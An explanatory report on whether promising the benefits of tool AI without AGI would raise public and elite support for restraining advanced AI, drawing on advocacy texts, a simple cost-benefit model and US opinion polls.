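# Does offering routes to abundance without AGI raise public and elite support for AI restraint?

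## What is the proposal, and how could it change support for restraint?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data or experience how to perform a task, whereas a conventional program follows instructions written in advance. For decades, nearly all useful AI was narrow. A program could play chess or read handwriting but do nothing else. The largest AI companies now build general systems that can each write software, discuss a medical scan and draft a contract, often working for long stretches without supervision. Several of these companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, started with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work and can pursue goals on its own. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

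Many researchers and public figures think that developing AGI could end in disaster, and they want governments or AI companies to hold it back. Restraint here means any policy or commitment that slows, pauses, bans or sets conditions on the development of the most capable general AI, from a safety test that a company must pass to an international treaty. The companies promise that AGI will cure diseases, speed up science and make people richer, which puts advocates of restraint at a political disadvantage because they seem to be asking the public to give up those benefits.

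One answer is to promise the same things by another route. Advocates most often mention tool AI, which is built for particular tasks under human direction and does not combine general ability with autonomy. They reason that people who believe the cures and the prosperity will come anyway have less reason to accept the risks of AGI and will more readily support limits on it. Whether the tools would deliver these benefits is a separate question from whether hearing about them changes opinion. Even if the tools are excellent, hearing about them might not make anyone readier to accept restraint.

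### The offer in the advocates' own texts

The fullest version of the proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Keep the Future Human* sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how well it performs them). A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but not very general or intelligent. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, was extremely capable, but only at Go. Aguirre thinks the danger lies in systems that rank high on all three properties, and he wants governments to close the "gates" to them. He proposes that governments measure and cap the computing power used to train AI systems and to run them. Developers whose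 systems combine the three properties would face strict liability for harm, and regulation would tighten with the level of risk.

Aguirre uses "full" AGI to mean a system that performs roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level, a higher bar than most definitions set. His "tool AI" is broader than narrow AI and can include general-purpose systems of about average human ability, as long as people have guaranteed control over them. People would therefore keep the chatbots they use now, or something close to them.

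Keep The Future Human's chapter on what to build instead of AGI, *Engineering the future*, says tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". Aguirre argues that some of the most capable existing systems are narrow and take little computation to train. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023. He adds that the world already has physicists, biologists and chemists, and that good tools would make them faster without replacing them. He also cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought the general models of that time could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if no larger ones were built.

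Aguirre concedes that immortality and the cure for all diseases will take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that if some great benefit turns out to need AGI, humanity can build it later, once it knows how to do so safely, and nearly everyone will still enjoy the result, whereas a disaster would be permanent. This is a good argument for a society that expects to last for centuries, but a weaker one for a person with a fatal illness, who would die before the benefits arrived.

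Keep The Future Human gives "a clear...maybe" as its answer to whether people can manage the tools. Aguirre worries about tools that give one malicious person the skills of a chemical weapons team, machines that impersonate people, large job losses, and personalised manipulation. He thinks these risks are probably manageable as long as the tools stay comparable in power to the leading systems of early 2025. A footnote adds that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the other two, so a very capable tool may be hard to keep as a tool. People who notice this may doubt that the offer is stable.

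Aguirre says little in the essay about how his proposal would persuade people. He says that people want useful tools and do not want to be replaced, and that they "can have one without the other". But he expects the political will for his programme to come from a widespread realisation of what AGI would do. Fear, or at least recognition of danger, is meant to supply the motive, while the tools are his answer to what happens next.

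The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is much shorter and has reached far more people. Aguirre's institute launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The one-sentence demand doesn't mention tools. The offer is in the preamble, which begins with the health and prosperity that innovative AI tools may bring.

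The press release puts more emphasis on the promise of tools. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the version now on the institute's website, Hardin (2026) wrote that leading figures want controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, urged the rapid development of tools that help cure diseases and called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary", a phrase the historian Yuval Noah Harari also used. Other signatories focused on safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of advancing safely toward superintelligence after scientists learn to design systems that cannot harm people. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, said that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures. A signature is therefore weak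 evidence that the promise of tools persuaded the person who signed.

The statement is also narrower than the essay. Aguirre would stop development before AGI, while the statement's signatories object only to superintelligence. A supporter of the statement could therefore accept AGI that falls short of superintelligence, along with any cures it brings, and would give up less than a supporter of the essay.

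Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and the institute's president, has tried the offer on live audiences. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he told one crowd that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and asked who wanted AI to help cure diseases. Many hands went up. He then asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete and replace it. This exchange cannot show that the offer changed anyone's mind, because the audience may already have disliked AGI and his question about AGI mentioned only its worst outcome.

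AI Pathways is an August 2025 project by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes beneficial technology. It explores what a future with tools and no AGI would look like in practice, through two scenarios that run to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviews with economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, including Aguirre. In the Tool AI scenario, developers scale up powerful systems with limited agency, designed to assist people, and society obtains many of the benefits usually associated with AGI. The other scenario concerns decentralised and defensive technology. The Foresight Institute presents the scenarios as plausible under certain conditions and open to criticism, without the endorsement of the people interviewed, and it offered $5,000 in prizes for comments on related forecasting questions. The project aimed to widen the range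 of futures that people consider. That is a reasonable first step towards changing opinion, since few people can prefer a future they have never heard described, but it does not show that opinion changes.

The direct statement of the mechanism is in a blog post, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025). The post argues for human intelligence amplification, which means using biological or technical methods to make people much smarter. A large number of human geniuses would then be the substitute for AGI. The post traces the usual case for AGI to the idea that human ingenuity has produced much of what people want, so a greater intelligence would produce more. If amplified humans were already curing cancer and ageing, nobody would need to gamble on AGI. According to tsvibt, abundance from another source would weaken both the motive to build AGI and the public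 justification for building it. A company that wants AGI for profit or power might keep its motive but still lose its best argument before legislators and voters. The post supports these claims by reasoning and has no data on opinion.

People may also be less willing to support restraint if they believe the world will stagnate or collapse without AGI, since that belief gives them a reason to accept a good deal of risk to get it soon. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, a forum post for readers who worry about AI, observes that many of them believe this. The post lists other grounds for hope, including abundant solar and nuclear energy, genetic engineering, life extension and ordinary automation. Several commenters were unmoved. One expected falling birth rates and engineered diseases to be fatal to a world without advanced AI, and another doubted that most of the listed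 fields would progress much within a lifetime. These readers are unusual, but the exchange illustrates the general problem that people can hear about alternatives to AGI and still not believe in them.

### The case that the largest benefits need general AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the best-known opposing account, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for hours, days or weeks, directs experiments and laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system has all three of Aguirre's properties to a high degree, so it is one that Aguirre wants to prevent from being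 built.

Most of the argument concerns biology. Amodei envisions AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has them run and invents new methods. Many biologists doubt that AI can transform their field, because an analysis program cannot produce better data than the experiments supply. Amodei agrees, but only about analysis programs. He believes that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR or the sequencing of genomes. He thinks their number is limited by talent, because the same few researchers often make them, frequently in small, poorly funded projects, and often years after they became possible. For instance, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. If powerful AI multiplied the rate of such discoveries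 by ten, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would take 5 to 10 years. He expects the results to include the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan.

If this is right, tools capture only part of the benefit, because the most important part comes from replacing scarce scientists. But parts of Amodei's argument support the other side. He does not expect a hundredfold acceleration, because any intelligence would have to wait for cells to grow, for animal experiments that take months and for clinical trials that take longer. He also describes AlphaFold, a narrow tool, as a proof of principle. And he compares progress with what human biologists would achieve anyway over the coming decades, so by his own account the main thing people lose without powerful AI is time. Aguirre concedes the same loss, but the two disagree about how long the delay would be and how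 much it matters compared with the danger.

How much people lose from delay depends heavily on how long they have left to live. Suppose that biology advances at an even pace. A person with 25 years left would see between a quarter and a half of Amodei's 50 to 100 years of progress with no help from AI. If tools doubled the pace, the same person would see between half and all of it. A patient with five years left would see only 10 to 20 per cent, even with the pace doubled. The offer of tools may well seem hollow to the patient, even if it seems generous to the person with 25 years left.

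Amodei expects much from AGI but also fears it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he doubts that human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that the same "country of geniuses" may be the most serious national security threat in a century. Like advocates of restraint, he believes that the prospect of a good future can move people politically. He says he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly because fear is not enough to rally people, who also need hope.

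### A simple model of support

A little arithmetic helps to show when the offer of a substitute should change a person's position and when it should not. Let *h* be the harm that the person thinks restraint would avert, and *b* the benefit that they expect from AGI. Let *s* be the share of that benefit, between 0 and 1, that they believe is available without AGI. All the other costs of restraint, such as falling behind a rival country, go into *c*. The person backs restraint when

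*h* > *b*(1 − *s*) + *c*.

The right-hand side is the total downside of restraint as the person sees it, which is the part of the benefit that would still be lost plus all other drawbacks. Offering a substitute is an attempt to raise *s*. The numbers below are invented, and their scale is arbitrary.

| Situation | *h* | *b* | *s* | *c* | *b*(1 − *s*) + *c* | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
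| No substitute in view | 40 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 | Opposes restraint |
| Believes in a substitute | 40 | 60 | 0.6 | 10 | 34 | Supports restraint |
| Same belief, strong fear of a rival | 40 | 60 | 0.6 | 45 | 69 | Opposes restraint |
| Expects little from AGI | 40 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 | Supports restraint |
| Substitute also lowers concern | 30 | 60 | 0.6 | 10 | 34 | Opposes restraint |

In the first two rows, the offer works as its advocates hope. With no substitute, the person weighs 40 against 70 and opposes restraint. Once they believe that 60 per cent of the benefit is available without AGI, the comparison becomes 40 against 34 and they support it. Rearranging the inequality shows that they switch when *s* exceeds 1 − (*h* − *c*)/*b*, which here is 1 − 30/60, or one half. If a speaker persuades this person that tools will provide a third of what AGI promises, the person still opposes restraint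 but is closer to switching.

With *c* at 45, no substitute is enough, because the other costs alone would outweigh the 40 even if tools supplied the whole benefit. An argument about rivals might move this person, and advocates do make such arguments. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Tegmark calls the objection about China a lobbyist's tactic and expects a government so concerned with control to forbid superintelligence at home. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb a nation's power instead of adding to it. If either of them persuades this person, he does so by lowering *c*, not by promising cures.

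The person who expects only 20 from AGI already supports restraint, so the offer adds nothing to their support. More generally, raising *s* can change a position only when *h* lies between *c* and *b* + *c*. These are people who fear AGI enough to want limits if they would lose little by them, but who also expect enough from AGI to be reluctant. Polls can give some idea of how many such people there are. If most of the public expects little from AGI, even an excellent argument about tools may barely change overall support.

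In the last row, news that controllable AI is going well leads the person to conclude that the problem is solving itself. They now think restraint would avert a harm of 30 instead of 40, which is less than the downside of 34, so the gain in support disappears. A fall of six points in *h* is enough to erase it. Talk of cures could also reduce support by making the benefits of AGI more vivid. If *b* rose from 60 to 90 while *s* stayed at 0.6, the downside of restraint would be 46, and the person would again be opposed.

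Some advocates challenge *b* itself. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, starts from the moral argument that if superintelligence would cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is letting people die. The guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, disputes the premise. Doubting that superintelligence would produce the cure is different from claiming that tools will produce it instead, though both reduce the same product in the inequality. A listener might accept one without the other, so an experiment that puts both into a single message cannot show which of them had the effect.

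The model is an aid to thought, and nobody has estimated it. Its terms are beliefs, which people seldom hold as numbers and may adopt from a party or public figure they trust. Some people reject any attempt to build a mind superior to the human one, whatever the benefits, so the model doesn't apply to them. It also leaves out salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. Someone may move from 39 against 40 to 41 against 40 and never think about AI again. RAND, the research organisation, has modelled the economic consequences of a world limited to assistive tools and of one with autonomous agents. Such work may eventually show the true value of *s*, the share of the benefit that tools could supply, but the inequality depends on what voters believe that share to be.

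### Substitutes, alternatives and two ways the offer can fail

In debates about restrictions, people use "substitution" to mean two things. The first is a substitute in the strict sense, which is another way to get the benefit that the restricted product or activity provides. A plant-based burger is a substitute for beef, and a narrow program that designs drugs is a substitute for an AGI that would design them. The second is an alternative policy, which replaces the restriction itself. It may be a milder measure, such as safety tests instead of a ban, or a technical fix that removes the harm without limiting the activity, such as a method of making AGI reliably obedient.

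Belief in a substitute should raise support for a restriction by reducing what people would give up, whereas belief in an alternative policy should lower support by making the restriction less necessary. The person in the table who believes in tools supports restraint by 40 to 34. If they come to think that safety tests would avert 15 of the 40 without a ban, the ban averts only the remaining 25, which is less than 34, and they turn against it. Evidence that people lose interest in a restriction after hearing of a technical fix is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a substitute.

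Tool AI can fall on either side of this line. A program that helps chemists find an antibiotic is clearly a substitute for part of what AGI promises. But Keep The Future Human also proposes an American "Apollo project" to build controllable, secure and trustworthy AI, with security features on the chips and mathematical proofs that a system can be switched off. Aguirre intends these measures to support closing the gates to AGI. A listener who hears only that engineers are making AI controllable could take this for a technical fix and wonder why a prohibition is still needed. The listener's reaction may depend largely on whether the speaker says plainly that the tools are offered instead of AGI.

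Crowding out is a fall in support for a restriction after people hear of a substitute or an alternative policy. The last row of the table is not quite an example, because that person already opposed restraint and the news failed to win them over. Suppose instead that someone expects almost nothing from AGI (*b* = 5), worries a good deal about rivals (*c* = 30) and puts the averted harm at 40. They support restraint, by 40 to 35. Then they hear about tool AI and come to believe in it, with *s* at 0.6. This lowers the total against restraint by only three points, to 32, because there was so little benefit to replace. If the same news lowers *h* to 30, they switch to opposing restraint. Crowding out is therefore a particular danger among people who already favour limits and never expected much from AGI, because the offer gives them little and can still make the danger seem less pressing. They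 may also be wrong to see less danger, since good tools do nothing to make AGI safe and one developer who carries on is enough to produce it.

In psychology, reactance is a response to threatened freedom. In disputes over restrictions, it means that people defend an existing practice because they resent the prospect of losing it. Someone who was indifferent to a product may begin to value it when a campaign opposes it, which appears in the model as a rise in *b* or *c*. Offering an alternative could reduce the resentment by leaving people a choice, but could also increase it if they take the offer as a sign that they will lose the familiar product and have to make do with a replacement.

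Restricting AGI may provoke less reactance than restricting food or cars, because a cure that does not exist yet is not part of anyone's daily habits, and Aguirre would let people keep general assistants of ordinary human ability. But he proposes caps on running AI as well as on training it, and these could affect services that people use every day. Patients and their families may also feel that a promised cure already belongs to them. If a survey measures only a drop in support, researchers cannot tell whether such anger or complacency caused it. They would also have to ask respondents whether the danger now seems smaller to them and whether they feel that somebody is trying to take something away.

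## How much do the promised benefits of advanced AI weigh with the public?

Offering other routes to abundance can win over only people who resist limits on AGI because they expect substantial benefits from it. No pollster has counted these people, but pollsters have asked Americans what they want from advanced AI, what they think it will bring and how far they would restrain it. The answers give a fair idea of how many people the offer could persuade.

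### Wanting the cures and rejecting the development

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) has the most detailed evidence on AGI itself. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", which correspond closely to AGI and superintelligence. Both descriptions ended with a note that proponents expect benefits and critics warn of risks. Respondents then rated a list of benefits as reasons to develop each technology.

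| Reason to develop expert-level AI | Good reason | Reason to develop superhuman AI | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 83% | Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% |
| Education and healthcare regardless of location or income | 75% | Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% |
| Accelerating economic growth | 70% | Competing with other countries | 59% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% | Ending disease, aging and death | 58% |
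| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% | Space exploration and colonization | 56% |
| Competing with other countries | 60% | Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% |
| New institutions for cooperation | 57% | | |

Curing diseases was a much more popular reason to develop AI than ending disease, aging and death. Only 8 per cent called the first a bad reason to develop expert-level AI, while 22 per cent called the second a bad reason to develop superhuman AI. This helps the case for tools, because few people object to seeking the cures that Aguirre thinks tools can help to find, while a sizeable minority objects to pursuing the immortality that restraint would delay.

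Most respondents still opposed developing expert-level AI (57 per cent) and superhuman AI (64 per cent) under current conditions. For expert-level AI, 17 per cent said that nobody should ever develop it, and 40 per cent said that developers should first show it to be safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30 per cent said that nobody should ever develop it. Only about one in six accepted development of either technology through normal business processes or faster.

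In the sample, 57 per cent rejected expert-level AI and 17 per cent did not call curing diseases a good reason, so at least 40 per cent must have rejected the technology while calling cures a good reason. At least seven in ten opponents therefore acknowledged the appeal of the cures and opposed the development anyway, although nobody had offered them the cures by another route. This suggests that a wish for cures does not keep most Americans from supporting restraint.

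The ratings are a poor measure of how much the benefits weigh, though, because respondents judged each benefit separately and never had to give one up. Curing diseases scored 19 points higher than the most widely accepted of the listed risks of expert-level AI, that systems might pursue their goals in harmful ways (64 per cent). If people had added up their own ratings, they might well have favoured going ahead. Those who would wait for proof of safety have also agreed only to a delay, and may expect to get the cures afterwards. Others may already assume that ordinary AI will find the cures, in which case a belief in substitutes partly explains the high figure. The firm did not ask about tools or vary what respondents read, so its data cannot show what an offer of substitutes would add.

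The firm also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 91 per cent called curing diseases a good reason and 71 per cent rejected expert-level AI under current conditions. Among the lowest scorers, the figures were 68 and 45 per cent. Better-informed people seem more likely both to find good reasons on each side and to favour restraint. But the low scorers were less likely to call almost anything a good reason, for or against, so careless answering may explain some of the difference.

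The Future of Life Institute, the sponsor, has a stake in these results. It published them on 19 October 2025, three days before it launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), calls them "a clear mandate" for caution. The descriptions presented both sides, but few people will object to waiting until a technology is safe. The summary itself calls for more studies by independent researchers.

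### How much restraint people already support

Pollsters unaffiliated with any campaign found similar views a year later. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent), while 8 per cent thought development too slow. Even fewer thought it too slow in two earlier polls, 2 per cent in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, and 1 per cent in a YouGov (2026) poll from late May.

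In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

A comparison with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026, released 30 September) shows that support depends heavily on how strict a measure the pollster describes.

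| Measure | Poll | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 86% |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 73% |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proof of safety | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 30% |
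| Never develop superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 30% |
| Never develop expert-level AI | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 17% |

The immediate pause drew 64 per cent support and the stop only 30, though the two policies are almost the same. The polls differ in date and sample, but the format of the questions probably matters more. The institute's respondents rated each approach separately and could support more than one. At least 37 per cent must have supported both the pause and slow, regulated development, since the two figures add up to 137. Quinnipiac made people choose one of four options, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many Americans will evidently accept a pause when asked about it alone, but prefer something milder when it is an option. Voters polled for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) likewise chose mandatory standards whenever these were offered.

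Only 9 per cent oppose safety standards, so offering substitutes can add little to support for them. It could add much more to support for the strict measures. In theory, substitutes should also matter more there, because forbidding AGI means giving up everything that only AGI could provide, whereas slowing AI down means giving up little of what people hope to get from it.

In Axios' poll *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to take their time and build AI properly at the first attempt, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 per cent preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. A large majority therefore accepted a delay without being offered another route to the benefits. But the wording somewhat favoured caution, since it paired slowness with getting things right and speed with getting them wrong. A question about a delayed cancer treatment might have divided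 people more evenly.

### Which promises people want, and which they believe

Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans did not want AI to play a role in religion or matchmaking. They were more open to using it for heavy data analysis, such as forecasting the weather or developing new medicines, which are typical uses of narrow AI.

Medicine is also the one field in which most people expect AI to do good. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of 1,330 US citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries. Only 19 per cent expected a positive impact on the economy and 14 per cent on household utility costs. Seventeen per cent expected a positive impact on the country over the next ten years, and 42 per cent expected a negative one.

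The economic figure is 51 points below the 70 per cent who told Bryson Gillette that economic growth was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. The questions differ, since one concerned a hypothetical future system and the other AI in general, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. People can agree that growth would be a good reason to build something and still doubt that the growth will come or that they will share in it. According to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, people polled by YouGov expected high earners and technology companies to gain and low-paid workers to be at risk. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten respondents thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

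This is a problem for the "abundance" framing. If most people do not expect AGI to make them richer, promising prosperity by another route offers to replace something they never counted on. In the inequality, *b* is small for prosperity, so raising *s* achieves little. Cures are a better offer because more people expect them and would miss them.

Even in medicine, public support for AI is limited. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll with the same title as the September one, found opinion almost evenly divided on whether AI would do more harm (45 per cent) or good (43 per cent) in health care. If an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent would still want both the tool and a human to read theirs, 14 per cent would want only the human and 3 per cent only the AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use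 Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets priority for a medical procedure.

Most people seem to want roughly what the advocates call tool AI, with a human in charge, but they would not necessarily trust whoever offered it. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to encourage, 71 per cent said scientific and medical advances, but 78 per cent said replacing human workers and the same share said more power for the companies. The September Quinnipiac poll found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An offer of tools from those companies would meet the same suspicion, and an offer from a campaign group might or might not fare better.

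Tools also do not address the public's larger worry. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. A strict limit on AGI mainly addresses the second concern. Someone who fears that a criminal will use AI to attack a hospital may find a promise of very capable tools alarming.

Some other people may not weigh the benefits at all. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5 per cent disagreed. The rest include people with no firm view, so not all of them object on principle. Still, the answers suggest that a fair number of people would object to AI however large its benefits, and that offering them other routes to those benefits would not change their view.

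All of these figures come from the United States and may be a poor guide to other countries. Where most people expect AI to bring jobs and rising incomes, *b* would be larger and fewer people would support restraint to begin with. The same offer would then have to make up for larger expected benefits, and there would be more people left to persuade.

### The fear of losing to China

The most common political objection to restraint in America concerns China, which falls under *c*, the drawbacks that no substitute can remove. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. When made to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than others, but more of them wanted regulation than didn't. The firm's March 2025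 survey found similar support for stricter domestic rules even if these made American companies less competitive.

In the 2025 survey, a majority of voters also wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's development of it, but voters put safety first when it conflicted with these aims. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar result from a Fox News poll. When made to choose, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

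For most voters, therefore, *c* is probably too small to block restraint. But these questions were about regulation, and a complete halt to AGI would put the country at greater risk of falling behind. Someone who accepts safety tests even if they narrow the country's lead might still refuse a ban, and tools would not change that person's mind unless they also seemed to keep the country strong.

### Strong opinions that few people act on

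Voters can hold alarming beliefs about AI without caring much about it as a political issue. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues.

Expecting human extinction seems to make hardly any difference to how highly voters rank AI as an issue. Of the 27 per cent of voters who expected extinction, 25 points left AI out of their top two issues and only about 2 points included it, or roughly one person in 14. Among the other 73 per cent, about 4 points included it, or one in 18. Both fractions are rough because the percentages are rounded.

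Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will remain theoretical until people notice effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed a ban on automation for most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make the issue matter. Voters may have become more concerned about AI since June, because Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centres became a prominent topic in the autumn's congressional campaigns. But disputes over data centres are often about electricity bills, and voters can care about those without caring about AGI.

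Offering substitutes for AGI would not obviously make restraint more urgent to the public. People would give up less by supporting restraint, but the offer gives them no reason to demand it this year, and a future cure from a non-AGI tool is at least as theoretical as a future catastrophe. If legislators fail to act on their voters' wishes because the issue has low salience, raising support by a few more percentage points will not help much.

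### Where the offer could still make a difference

Majorities already favour most limits, so an offer of substitutes has more room to deepen support, make it last and reach AI enthusiasts than to raise the share of people in favour. It could even lower that share. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent back safety standards and 14 per cent do not. If news of controllable tools won over a fifth of the 14 per cent, but reassured a twentieth of the 86 per cent so that they lost interest, support would gain 2.8 points and lose 4.3. The two rates are invented, but when support is this high, losing a small fraction of supporters is enough to cancel a fairly successful appeal.

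Deeper support would mean moving people from wanting to slow AI down to wanting to stop it, or from "somewhat concerned" to "very concerned". In the Quinnipiac poll, 35 per cent of respondents were somewhat concerned about the threat to human survival and 38 per cent were very concerned. An offer of abundance without AGI could plausibly persuade people who prefer a slowdown because they think stopping would mean giving up too much, but it is unlikely to persuade those who think the danger doesn't justify a full stop.

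Respondents have so far approved of limits in the abstract, but their support also needs to last once restraint means giving up something specific. If a company announced that its next general model had found a treatment for a common cancer, *b* would become much more vivid, and people who already believed that tools could find such treatments might be less easily swayed. This is perhaps the best argument for making the offer early, though none of these polls tests it.

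Party politics could also make support for restraint less durable. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 per cent. Rutgers University found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Majorities of both parties still want strict regulation. But if restraint becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may need a reason to keep supporting it, and the prospect of growth and cures without AGI might be one.

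Enthusiasts have the largest *b*, so in principle they have the most to gain from a substitute. In the Bryson Gillette survey they were the 17 per cent who accepted the development of expert-level AI under current conditions. Nearly two-thirds of them were men, a third were under 35, a fifth worked in technology and 40 per cent used AI every day. Support for unrestricted development reached 52 per cent among people who work on AI and machine learning, although this group's most supported approach was heavily regulated development. Not all enthusiasts oppose regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 43 per cent of those who expected AI to be very positive for the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Only about 90 respondents were that optimistic, so the figure could easily be off by ten points. Enthusiasts may be harder to win over to a substitute than their hopes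 for AI suggest, because people who use the most capable general models every day have the most reason to doubt that narrower tools could do as well.

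## What have experiments on AI messages and AI policy choices found?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people they can have AI's benefits without AGI increases their support for restraint. Researchers have instead tested messages about the risks and rewards of AI, or asked people to choose between ways of governing it.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (June 2026) may come closer. According to its public registry entry, participants watch one of three randomly assigned sets of videos, and the researchers then measure their support for AI regulation and other outcomes. The videos' content is hidden for now, but most of the outcomes concern jobs, income and redistribution, so the videos probably don't offer tools in place of AGI.

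### A ban against safety standards

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls Americans on AI, questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It described three ways of governing the most advanced AI and had voters choose between two at a time. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proves they would be safe. Under mandatory standards, companies could keep building but would have to add safeguards against extreme risks. With no regulation, companies would have no new duties, and users would be responsible for anything illegal. The institute also asked about data centres in the voter's own community.

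| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when the alternative was standards. This fall could have happened without anyone changing their mind about the ban, because a voter who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. The same is true of the 19-point fall for data centres. A forced choice shows only which of two options people prefer, so it cannot show whether hearing about standards made the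 ban itself less attractive.

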